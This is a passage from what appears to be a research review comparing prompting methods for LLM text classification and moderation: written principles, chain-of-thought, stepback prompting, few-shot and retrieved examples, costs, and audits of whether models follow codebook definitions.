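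| FLAN-UL2 | Ranking | 4.96 | 11.14 | 11.05 | 1.57 | 18.69 | 9.48 | 7.18 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Consolidation | 4.77 | 15.11 | 14.17 | 0.04 | 19.37 | 10.69 | 8.52 |

"Own principles" means the classifier wrote one set of principles for the task from four random examples. The principles in the three rows below it came from the pool of 36 drafts by six models.

Consolidated principles have the highest mean score with both classifiers, and chain-of-thought prompting has the lowest. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the two classifiers' scores on irony by 9.31 and 6.87 points, and it lowered FLAN-T5-XXL's score on emotions by 14.23 points.

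Every alternative to the plain prompt gained at least 12 points on PC2, apparently because the plain prompt was so poor there, and this inflates every mean in the table. Without PC2, stepback prompting yields almost no mean gain, and the mean gain from consolidation falls to 4.60 points with FLAN-T5-XXL and 8.52 with FLAN-UL2. However, consolidation's lead over stepback prompting grows from 3.9 to 5.2 points with FLAN-T5-XXL and from 6.4 to 6.7 with FLAN-UL2.

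The paper's abstract gives the gains from principles as 1.55% to 19.37%. The 1.55% minimum is correct only if one picks the best of the three multi-model variants for each dataset and classifier, but someone using the method would have to choose a variant before seeing the test scores. With consolidation, which Wei and colleagues recommend, the gains range from 0.04 to 19.37 points, and three of the ten are below 1.5 points.

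### Where the lead over stepback comes from

FLAN-UL2 gained 4.17 points when it wrote its own principles, compared with 4.28 from stepback prompting. Without PC2, the gains were 1.95 and 1.85. Principles therefore had no advantage over stepback prompting for this classifier unless other models wrote them, including much stronger ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FLAN-T5-XXL did benefit from its own principles, mostly on emotions and financial news, gaining 5.69 points compared with 3.05 from stepback prompting.

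Having better models write the principles helped mainly on two datasets. Switching FLAN-UL2 from its own principles to the consolidated ones added 15 points on emotions and 11 on financial news, but only 0.2 each on irony and PC1. Emotions and financial news are also the only tasks with more than two categories, which fits the pattern in political event coding. On irony, a strong model may have little to add, since the finished principles read much like a dictionary entry.

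The stepback baseline was also weaker than the original method. Wei and colleagues gave the classifier no demonstration of the abstraction step. They asked it for "the principles or important features" that distinguish the categories, then added its answer to the prompt and had it classify the text. The question seems to be about the categories in general rather than the particular tweet, so the answers should be similar for every tweet. In effect, the classifier wrote its own principles without examples and rewrote them for each text.

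A fairer comparison would have been to ask Claude the same question once and reuse its answer for every tweet. That is principle-based prompting without examples, and it might have done nearly as well. When Liu, Yu and He had GPT-4o write hypotheses about a category, those written without examples were as accurate as those written with 30. If that holds here, a practitioner could skip the sampling and the 36 drafts and ask the best available model how to tell the categories apart.

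Small differences in the table mean little. The five runs used the same principles with little randomness in the output, so they don't show how well another set would have done. The random draft was apparently drawn only once for each dataset, from a pool in which the two FLAN models had written a third of the drafts. The test sets also add noise. If a classifier is right on 65% of tweets, its measured accuracy on 784 tweets has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 784), or 1.7 points. The noise is smaller when two prompts label the same tweets, but a gain of 0.45 points on irony could still easily be chance, whereas FLAN-UL2's gains of 11 to 15 points on emotions and financial news could not.

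The table also reports only gains, without the baseline scores. A 15-point gain could raise macro-F1 from 0.40 to 0.55, which is still too low for most people to use the classifier, or from 0.75 to 0.90, which might be high enough to replace human coders.

### Counting the calls

The emotion test set has 1,421 tweets. Labelling all of them takes this many model calls:

| Prompt | Calls |
|---|---|
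| Zero-shot | 1,421 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1,421 |
| Stepback | 1,421 × 2 = 2,842 |
| Own principles | 1,421 + 1 = 1,422 |
| Principles, consolidation | 1,421 + 36 + 1 = 1,458 |
| Principles, ranking | 1,421 + 36 + 16 = 1,473 |

Stepback prompting adds one call per text and consolidation adds 37 in total, so consolidation needs fewer calls for any task with more than 37 texts. Most of that difference would disappear if the model answered stepback prompting's general question only once per task. That would be possible here, but not on physics problems, where each question needs a different principle.

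Calls also differ in length, which affects their cost. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares models for labelling political texts, reports that output tokens cost more than input tokens and that a reasoning model can write hundreds or thousands of them before it answers. When the output is a short label, input accounts for most of the cost. Principles add to the input of every call, while a request to reason adds to the more expensive output. Two sentences of principles about irony will usually cost less than a paragraph of reasoning, but a policy as long as Meta's, at more than 26,000 words, could easily cost more.

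### Asking newer models to think step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting may have scored low because FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2 were bad at reasoning, so the result might not hold for later models. Some evidence from later models suggests that written rules still help more than a request to reason. In the tests by Petridis and colleagues, mean F1 was 0.53 with or without the request and 0.73 with learned principles. Nakamura and colleagues found that agreement with human coders rose about five times as much with explicit rules as with a request to reason, though both effects were small.

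The two can also go together. In their event coding study, He and colleagues took the enriched codebook and added five questions for the model to work through before it answered, such as who did what to whom and whether the action was verbal or material. Macro-F1 on the fifteen categories fell for all four models:

| Model | Names only | Enriched codebook | Enriched codebook with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
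| Gemma 2 | 0.520 | 0.718 | 0.520 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.504 | 0.610 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.395 | 0.587 | 0.503 |
| Mistral | 0.409 | 0.617 | 0.405 |
| Mean | 0.457 | 0.633 | 0.477 |

Reasoning removed nearly all the benefit of the codebook, but the models may have failed to state an answer properly rather than chosen the wrong one. He and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not find a valid label in it, and small models that write several paragraphs often lose track of the required format. The drop in the average score on the two broad categories, from 0.91 to 0.81, supports this explanation, because thinking about an event seems unlikely to make a model confuse cooperation with conflict so much more often. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 for the two broad categories directly, it scored 0.935 with reasoning, close to the 0.940 it reached with the compact codebook.

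On a subset of 312 events, the models were slightly more accurate with reasoning (64.2%) than without it (61.9%). Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ when some categories are rare, but a gap this wide is odd, and the paper does not explain it. The safest conclusion is that reasoning did not help these small models much. Anyone who uses it should check how many answers lack a usable label.

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested larger and newer models without any principles in the prompt. One of their five datasets has the same 784 irony tweets that Wei and colleagues used. They compared a direct answer with the familiar "Let's think step by step", and for some models with longer reasoning, for which they allowed up to 2,048 tokens. The macro-F1 scores on irony, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

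| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 79.0 | 77.1 | 75.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 62.0 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 65.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0 | 66.1 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.4 | 60.1 | – |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of five of the nine models. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 gained the most, but their direct answers had scored below the 50 or so expected from guessing, so something was clearly wrong with those answers. Almost any change to the prompt might have fixed the problem, as on PC2.

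Guo and colleagues say that simple reasoning prompts typically improve large models' performance by 1% to 3%. In their tables, however, a plain request to reason step by step raised macro-F1 by an average of only 0.5 points across the five large models and all five datasets. All of that gain came from DeepSeek-V3.2, while the other four models lost 0.3 points on average. They also conclude that reasoning helps most with subjective categories such as irony and sarcasm, but the step-by-step request lowered the large models' macro-F1 on irony by an average of 0.4 points.

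Longer reasoning did better, with an average gain of 1.9 points across the same models and datasets. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and GPT-5.2 improved, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max got slightly worse. But longer reasoning used many more tokens. Guo and colleagues' efficiency scores imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 58 tokens per irony tweet, counting the prompt, when it answered directly, 310 when it thought step by step and 907 with longer reasoning. More elaborate schemes used even more tokens and could lower scores. Having DeepSeek-V3.2 explore a tree of possible lines of thought lowered its score on sorting news by topic from 81 to 65.

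Reasoning also failed to help on financial news. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, used all 4,845 sentences of Financial PhraseBank, the source of Wei and colleagues' financial dataset. GPT-4o answering directly was the best of the combinations they tested without further training. On the sentences where every annotator agreed, its macro-F1 was 0.895, compared with 0.841 after brief reasoning and 0.866 after longer reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 0.890 when answering directly, 0.776 after brief reasoning and 0.799 after longer reasoning.

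Vamvourellis and Mehta blame overthinking. The annotators gave their impression of how a sentence might move a share price. To take an invented example, a model that reasons at length about a plain report that a firm will move its head office may infer that costs will fall and call the news positive, while most people would call it neutral.

One of their own results casts doubt on part of this explanation. In another version of the prompt, the model gave its label first and explained it afterwards. GPT-4.1 still fell to 0.830, even though an explanation cannot influence a label that has already been written. So the different wording or format of the prompt probably caused more than half of the loss, and reasoning caused only the rest.

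### Models trained to reason

Asking a model to reason changes only the prompt, whereas developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for them. A poor result for "Let's think step by step" with an ordinary model therefore doesn't show how well a reasoning model would classify.

Vamvourellis and Mehta included one such model, o3-mini, which scored only 0.797 on the sentences that all annotators agreed on, even with a prompt that asked for just the label. But o3-mini is also a small model, so its lower score may be unrelated to reasoning. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model would test this.

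In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without reasoning on two tasks, detecting unsafe prompts and chatbot responses and detecting answers that a source text does not support. They turned off reasoning in models such as QwQ-32B by starting their output with an empty chain of thought. They also prompted ordinary models to reason or not, and tested models fine-tuned for the two tasks.

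Reasoning generally raised accuracy in all three groups. But a platform that removes posts automatically can tolerate only a few false alarms, and this matters more to it than accuracy. Chegini and colleagues therefore also measured recall after raising the score a text needs to be flagged until the classifier flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. For QwQ-32B, recall averaged 30.6% over nine safety datasets without reasoning and 16.8% with it. If these rates held for 10,000 posts of which 2.7% break the rules, as on Bluesky, the model would catch about 83 of the 270 violations without reasoning and 45 with it, with about 97 false alarms either way.

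The reason seems to be that models become overconfident as they reason. They tend to commit to one side, so their final probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1. In one case, the model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. No threshold can separate mistakes like this from the clearest violations, because both get probabilities close to 1.

One exception to this pattern was questions about COVID-19, where reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6% at the same rate of false alarms. For detecting unsupported answers, averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked about as well as the better of the two on each dataset, but it requires running the model twice.

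Chegini and colleagues also gave the reasoning models a written rule, telling them to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, this raised QwQ-32B's recall from 21.5% to 40.1%, again with at most 1% false alarms. Models without reasoning gained less from the rule, though they still had higher recall overall. So models that reason may make better use of a written rule, at least a simple one like this. Kim and colleagues found something similar with biomedical guidelines, where reasoning helped slightly more when the guidelines were in the prompt.

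### How much room newer models leave

A good zero-shot score limits what any prompt can add. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted label instead of text. The prompt had one written criterion per category and no examples. On 1,000 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, GPT-6 Luna labelled 96% correctly and TypeSafe's Jev labelled 92% correctly.

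FLAN-UL2 gained 14 points of macro-F1 on sentences from the same collection when given consolidated principles. A model that is already 96% accurate can gain at most 4 points of accuracy. The criteria may have contributed to the 96%, but no test measured accuracy without them.

Other financial tasks leave much more room for improvement. With one criterion per category, GPT-6 Luna scored 66% and Jev 73% at classifying statements about monetary policy as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither. They scored only 40% and 39% at sorting Chinese risk warnings into four levels of severity. Severity is harder to judge than whether news is good or bad, because whoever designed the scale chose where one level ends and the next begins.

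Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, found similar differences between tasks. They tested 19 current language models on 18 social science tasks from an earlier, larger study, using that study's zero-shot prompts and adding only a line that asked for the model's confidence. On figures of speech, Claude Opus 5 had a macro-F1 of 92.0, compared with 17.5 for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of that improvement probably came from following the required format better, because GPT-4 scored below the 25.0 expected from guessing.

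The best of the 19 models scored 31.4 on empathy in online peer-support conversations, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled conversations had reached 71.6 in the earlier study, so the labels follow a pattern, which the zero-shot prompts evidently failed to convey. Fuller principles might help if the annotators followed a convention that someone can put into words, although the models would also have to apply it instead of their default interpretation of empathy.

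## Principles compared with labelled examples

Labelled examples can convey conventions that are hard to put into words. Majumdar and colleagues compare rules to the civil law tradition, which relies on written codes, and examples to common law, which draws on earlier rulings.

### What a rule and an example each convey

Suppose a platform could score every insult for severity, from 0 to 1, and removes those above 0.6. A principle can state this boundary directly. A demonstration gives one point and the side it falls on, such as an insult of severity 0.3 that the platform allowed. If another demonstration has an insult of severity 0.8 that the platform removed, the boundary could still be anywhere between the two. With n examples spread evenly at random over the scale, the gap around a boundary at t has an expected width of

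$$\frac{2 - t^{\,n+1} - (1-t)^{\,n+1}}{n+1} \approx \frac{2}{n+1}$$

For a boundary at 0.6, this is about 0.22 with eight examples and 0.02 with 100.

The gap matters less if someone picks examples similar to the text being judged. Examples showing that the platform removed insults of severity 0.88 and 0.91 are enough to judge one of severity 0.9. But this only works with a large collection of labelled texts, since a small one may contain nothing similar.

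Real principles don't give numerical thresholds, so a rule against "severe" insults leaves open how severe an insult must be. A few labelled examples can settle that. Exceptions are usually easier to state than to show with examples. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had models sort the titles of bills in the US Congress by topic. The models often put bills about abortion under health, but the codebook puts them under civil rights. The researchers added a note about this to the prompt. Randomly chosen examples would have conveyed this exception only if at least one was about abortion.

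### Up to eight examples per category

Wei and colleagues compared their consolidated principles with prompts that had one, two, four or eight demonstrations per category. The table shows the gain in macro-F1, in percentage points, over zero-shot prompting:

| Classifier | Dataset | Principles | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Irony | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
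| FLAN-T5-XXL | Emotions | 12.13 | 7.82 | 4.17 | 1.92 | 2.58 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | Financial | 4.38 | 1.57 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | PC1 | 1.43 | 0.22 | 1.49 | – | – |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | PC2 | 16.21 | 17.36 | 17.31 | – | – |
| FLAN-UL2 | Irony | 4.77 | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.66 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Emotions | 15.11 | 0.94 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Financial | 14.17 | 8.22 | 10.42 | 11.49 | 11.32 |
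| FLAN-UL2 | PC1 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.47 | – | – |
| FLAN-UL2 | PC2 | 19.37 | 16.98 | 17.41 | – | – |

With FLAN-UL2, principles beat few-shot prompting at every number of examples tested on four of the five datasets. With FLAN-T5-XXL, they did so only on emotions and financial news, but on the other three datasets they were at most 1.15 points behind the best few-shot result. PC1 and PC2 have no results for four or eight examples because the long product descriptions used up the memory.

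Stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the principles, so the principles contained some of those models' knowledge, whereas the demonstrations provided only labels. The principles FLAN-UL2 wrote for itself beat the best few-shot result on irony but lost on the other four datasets. FLAN-T5-XXL's own principles won on irony, emotions and financial news. The table is therefore good evidence that using a stronger model's principles helps, but weaker evidence that principles in general work better than examples.

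More examples often brought no further gain. On emotion classification, FLAN-T5-XXL's gain fell from 7.82 points with one example per category to 1.92 with four. Wei and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details in the examples distracted the model. Prompt length may also have contributed, because FLAN-T5-XXL accepts only 512 tokens. Four examples for each of four emotions make 16 tweets, which at 30 tokens each would take up 480 tokens and leave almost no room for the instructions and the tweet to be classified.

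These limits made short prompts valuable. The principles for emotions were about as long as eight tweets (two per category), those for irony about as long as eight tweets (four per category), and those for financial news about as long as six sentences (two per category). On PC1 and PC2, the principles were shorter than one example per category. FLAN-UL2 accepts 2,048 tokens, a higher limit but still a low one for product descriptions. Newer models accept far more. Majumdar and colleagues, for instance, ran most of their open models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. For texts as short as tweets, prompt length now mainly affects cost.

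More recent models also seem to need only a few examples. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, a single example improved results considerably over zero-shot prompting, while using more than a handful brought little or no further benefit. The paper recommends choosing examples similar to the text being classified.

### Earlier moderation decisions as examples

Similar examples did not help in ModerationBench, a collection of Bluesky posts. Majumdar and colleagues cut the policy down to its label descriptions and added ten earlier posts for each of Bluesky's nine labels, plus ten safe ones. They chose these posts at random, by typicality for each label (closeness to the label's average embedding), or by similarity to the post under review. Open models could not fit so many images into one prompt, so they judged each post in three calls, one each for sexual, graphic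 and hostile content.

Typical examples worked best. On the random posts, the strongest models did about as well with them as with the full policy:

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
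| GPT-5.6 | Full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The sample contains so few violations that none of these differences in F1 means much. The shift from precision to recall is clearer, as examples made Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. Other open models, including the Qwen models, did worse with examples than with the policy.

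The most similar examples did worst. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts flagged was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. The number of harmless posts labelled "rude" more than doubled, from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the most similar ones.

The way the researchers selected the examples probably explains much of this. The program picked the ten most similar posts under each label, so even a harmless post came with ten rude posts that resembled it. The safe examples all came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. A harmless post that swears at a printer reads more like a rude user's post than a university's, so nearly all the examples that resemble it would be violations.

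Some of the examples were probably also mislabelled. Their labels came from Bluesky's system, which had labelled some other posts the researchers judged harmless. Among posts Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 classified 27 as safe when given the full policy but unsafe when given typical examples. The human annotators also judged 22 of them safe. One of the 27 read "Performative horseshit", which is crude but arguably not an attack on anyone.

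Examples were also much more expensive. These are the costs of labelling all 4,000 posts with the two commercial models:

| Prompt | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | $41 | $63 |
| Typical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Random examples | $158 | $819 |
| Most similar examples | $494 | $2,553 |

Gemma 4 took about 0.95 seconds per post with the full policy. It was roughly 6.5 times slower with typical examples and 16 times slower with the most similar ones. A computer can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the result, but when the examples change with each post, it has to process them every time. Much of the processing time comes from images, so text-only examples would be faster. Explicit images also led Gemini to refuse to process 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained written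 instructions.

### Retrieving the nearest examples

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, got the opposite result on political texts. They used three of the codebooks that Halterman and Keith had prepared, on party manifestos (49 categories), protests in the United States (five) and political violence in Pakistan (twelve). For each new text, a program searched thousands of labelled texts for the ones with the most similar embeddings, whatever their category, and put the nearest 8, 10 or 20 into the prompt. The weighted F1 scores on the test sets were:

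| Model | Prompt | Manifestos | Protests | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Label names only | 0.394 | 0.665 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | Codebook | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral 7B | Codebook and random examples | 0.396 | 0.615 | 0.635 |
| Mistral 7B | Codebook and nearest examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Mistral 7B | Nearest examples only | 0.555 | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Label names only | 0.443 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
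| Llama 3.3 70B | Codebook | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Codebook and random examples | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Codebook and nearest examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nearest examples only | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| No language model | Vote of nearest examples | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

The nearest examples helped far more than the codebook did on manifestos and violence. Random examples always scored below the nearest ones. They did worse than no examples on protests, but better than the codebook alone on violence.

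The last row uses no language model, only a program that gives each text the most common label among its nearest examples. On manifestos, this vote recovers (0.515 − 0.404)/(0.551 − 0.404), or about three quarters, of what Mistral gained from adding the nearest examples to the codebook. On violence it recovers 93%, and the range over both datasets, including the validation texts, is 74% to 93%. Mistral may therefore have done little more than copy the most common label. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) similarly found that language models behave much like ordinary classifiers when the examples in the prompt are highly relevant.

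Llama, the larger model, contributed more itself, as the same calculation gives only about 35% on manifestos and 55% on violence. Language models help most where the examples disagree. When a manifesto sentence's nearest examples all had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%. When the two leading labels had almost equal support, the vote was right only 28.9% of the time and Mistral 47.6%.

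The nearest examples can mislead a model. The correct category for the sentence "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit" is market regulation. All eight retrieved sentences were also about what Plaid Cymru, a Welsh party, wants or believes, but they had six different labels, and only one sentence had the correct label. Mistral chose economic growth, the label of the most similar sentence. Labelled sentences from the same manifesto are still useful on average, since leaving them out lowered Mistral's score from 0.551 to 0.483, but a researcher who starts on a new party's manifesto won't have them.

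Mishra and colleagues also tried retrieving two examples from every category, much as Majumdar and colleagues had retrieved ten for every label. For both models, this did worse on manifestos and violence than unrestricted retrieval of the same number of examples. When every category has the same number of examples, their labels no longer indicate which category is most likely. The result supports the explanation that the selection method caused many of the false alarms on Bluesky. Retrieving the nearest posts regardless of label, from a pool that includes ordinary harmless posts, might have worked better there.

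### Classifying by precedent alone

If a vote of similar examples does most of the work, a platform could leave out the language model at the decision stage. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe such a system, CaseLaw, developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It works as follows:

1. **Extract the relevant content.** A model called NoteCap picks out suspicious passages from a post, summarises its main claim, and records its topic and type of expression.
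2. **Find precedents.** An embedding model compares this record with a library of 40,000 labelled cases and retrieves the 16 most similar.
3. **Check the thresholds.** A case counts only if it is similar enough to the new post. Each case has its own threshold, which is higher for cases whose risk is only implied.
4. **Count the votes.** The most common label among the remaining cases wins. If no case passes its threshold, a person reviews the post.

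In symbols, the chosen label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \big|\{\, i \in N_{16}(x) : y_i = \ell,\ s_i \ge \tau_i \,\}\big|$$

Here N₁₆(x) is the set of the 16 nearest cases to post x, y_i is the label of case i, s_i is its similarity to the post and τ_i is its threshold. If nine cases pass their thresholds and five of them have the label "mid-risk", the post gets that label.

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on posts about antagonism between men and women, with four levels of risk. They then revised the policy, which changed the labels of 20% of the posts, and updated the library. The average precision over the four levels, in percent, was:

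| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8 | 45.9 |
| Retrieved examples, labels not updated | 64.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 |

Recall followed the same pattern. The prompt with the policy did badly, perhaps because levels of severity are hard to define in words, as with the Chinese risk warnings that GPT-6 Luna and Jev could not sort reliably. Retrieved examples probably did worse because their labels still followed the old policy.

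CaseLaw is "training-free", as Lu and colleagues call it, only after a lot of preparation, including training NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts. Most of the accuracy depends on NoteCap. On a balanced test of safe and unsafe posts, precision for safe posts was 85.6% with NoteCap and 66.0% when the system compared the original posts directly. Two posts can share a topic and most of their words while only one of them is hostile, so ordinary similarity is a poor guide to whether a post breaks the rules. A policy change also means relabelling every case it affects. If 20% of the library's labels changed, as in the full dataset, about 8,000 cases would need relabelling, whereas a moderator can change a prompt by editing a sentence.

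### Choosing between them, or using both

The number of labelled texts explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Wei and colleagues used at most eight examples per category, which leave wide gaps around the boundary between categories. Mishra and colleagues searched sets of 4,710 to 20,930 labelled texts, so most new texts closely resembled a labelled one. Principles are the better choice when only a handful of labelled texts are available, especially if a strong model writes the principles. Retrieving the nearest labelled texts is worth trying when there are thousands, provided that similar texts tend to have the same label. This seems to be true of reports of political violence but much less true of rudeness.

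Stronger models need examples less, because they get more out of written rules. On violence, adding the nearest examples to the codebook raised Mistral's score by 0.226 but Llama's by only 0.102, mainly because Llama did much better with the codebook alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that as models get better at following instructions, well-written instructions can replace examples. Their program, GEPA, revises instructions after errors and adds no examples. Over six tasks, it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2, a program that optimises instructions and examples together. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter. MIPROv2 scored only 57.1 without examples, so GEPA's advantage must come from better instructions, not from leaving examples out. However, most of the tasks were mathematics or multi-step questions, not classification.

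Whether examples take more words than rules depends on the length of the texts. The violence reports have a median of 27 words, so 20 of them come to roughly 540 words, far fewer than the 3,014 in Bluesky's policy. The protest articles have a median of 444 words, so ten come to about 4,400.

Combining principles with labelled examples doesn't necessarily add their benefits. Gunes and colleagues tested every combination of label descriptions, clarifying notes and examples with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Any one of the three produced most of the improvement, and adding the others usually helped only a little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Mishra and colleagues found that the nearest examples mostly worked as well or better without the codebook.

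Combining principles with labelled examples makes sense in two situations. One is when the principles contain a vague term that a few examples can clarify. Promises in Çelebi and Penczynski's study may be such a case, since worked examples helped there and definitions alone did not. The other is when some categories are rare, since a search may find no examples of them. For protest articles in the rare category "demonstration", the retrieved examples included the correct label only 12% of the time. Llama's macro-F1 on protests fell from 0.480 to 0.411 when it received the nearest examples along with the codebook. A codebook describes every category, so it is safer to keep it and check the rare categories separately.

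Anyone who combines principles with labelled examples also has to keep them consistent. A policy change means updating both the rules and the examples, because outdated labels can pull the model back towards the old policy.

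## Whether the model follows the principles or its own concept

A high score can't show whether a model follows its principles, because a label can come from the written definition, the category's name or the model's prior concept, and for most texts all three give the same label. To find out which one the model uses, researchers have to set up cases where the three give different labels, then measure adherence, which is how closely the predictions follow the written definition.

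### When "protest" means rally

Suppose a codebook has two categories, with these simplified definitions:

- PROTEST: a crowd gathers to oppose something.
- RALLY: a crowd gathers to support something.

A news report describes 200 nurses who gathered outside a hospital to oppose staff cuts. Now let the two labels exchange definitions, so that PROTEST means a crowd in support and RALLY a crowd in opposition:

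| Codebook | Answer by definition | Answer by name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PROTEST | PROTEST |
| Definitions exchanged | RALLY | PROTEST |

With the original codebook, a model that ignores the definitions still gets the right answer, so even a perfect score on many reports like this one would not show whether it follows them. When the definitions are exchanged, a single answer shows whether the model used the written definitions or its own concept.

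The same test works with any number of categories. A codebook pairs each label ℓⱼ with a definition dⱼ, and the test attaches every definition to a different label:

$$(\ell_j, d_j) \;\rightarrow\; (\ell_{\pi(j)}, d_j), \qquad \pi(j) \neq j \text{ for every } j$$

Here π is the rearrangement. If human coders put a text in category j, the answer ℓ_π(j) matches the new definition and ℓⱼ matches the original label. Any other answer matches neither.

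### The reassignment audit

Mishra and colleagues ran this test on their three political datasets. Mistral 7B labelled 1,000 documents from each, under ten different rearrangements and with no labelled examples in the prompt. The average results, in percent of documents, were:

| Dataset | New definition | Original label | Another label | No valid label | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 | 12.5 |
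| Violence | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 | 8.3 |
| Manifestos | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 | 2.0 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the chance of picking any particular label at random from the 8, 12 or 49 in the codebook. Mistral followed the new definitions about as often as it would have by guessing at random.

The definitions still had an effect. With the intact codebook, Mistral's weighted F1 on the violence reports was about 0.55, but under reassignment it gave the original label only 21% of the time. The gap is too large to be explained by the difference between the two measures. A model that ignored the definitions would have kept giving its old answers, but most of Mistral's answers matched neither the old label nor the new definition. The new definitions apparently disrupted its answers more than they redirected them. On the protest articles it kept to the original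 labels much more, perhaps because names such as "rally" and "march" are so informative.

A larger model did only somewhat better. Mishra and colleagues tested several models on 200 documents per dataset with a single rearrangement:

| Dataset | Outcome (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | New definition | 16.5 | 28.0 | 24.5 |
| Protests | Original label | 56.0 | 45.5 | 57.0 |
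| Violence | New definition | 6.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Violence | Original label | 15.5 | 32.5 | 45.0 |
| Manifestos | New definition | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Manifestos | Original label | 28.5 | 31.5 | 49.5 |

On protests and violence, Llama 3.3 70B gave the original label about twice as often as it followed the new definition, and it never followed the new definition on manifestos. Another rearrangement could give rather different numbers, since Mistral's adherence on violence had a standard deviation of 6.5 points in the ten-rearrangement test.

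Fine-tuning made the models more accurate but in most cases did not make them follow the codebook more closely. Mishra and colleagues trained LoRA weights for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the human labels for each dataset, then repeated the audit. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Adherence to the codebook fell for both models on protests, by 3.9 and 3.0 points. It rose reliably only for Llama on manifestos, by 2.0 points, which was less than the 4.6-point rise in agreement with the original labels.

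This is expected, because every training text came with its original label, so a model could reduce its errors by linking texts directly to labels, whatever the definitions said. Weighted F1 under the original codebook also improved in all six cases. A researcher who looked only at that score would have concluded that the fine-tuned models applied the codebook better, and would have missed that they had become harder to redirect with a new one.

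### Examples that agree with the new definitions

Adherence is much higher when labelled examples support the new definitions. Mishra and colleagues exchanged one pair of labels in each dataset: PROTEST and RALLY, ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM, and support for welfare and support for environmental protection. They also put the nearest labelled examples in the prompt. These had either their old labels, which contradicted the new definitions, or new labels that agreed with them. The weighted F1 scores on the test sets were:

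| Model | Dataset | New definitions, old example labels | New definitions, new example labels | Nothing exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Protests | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Mistral 7B | Violence | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
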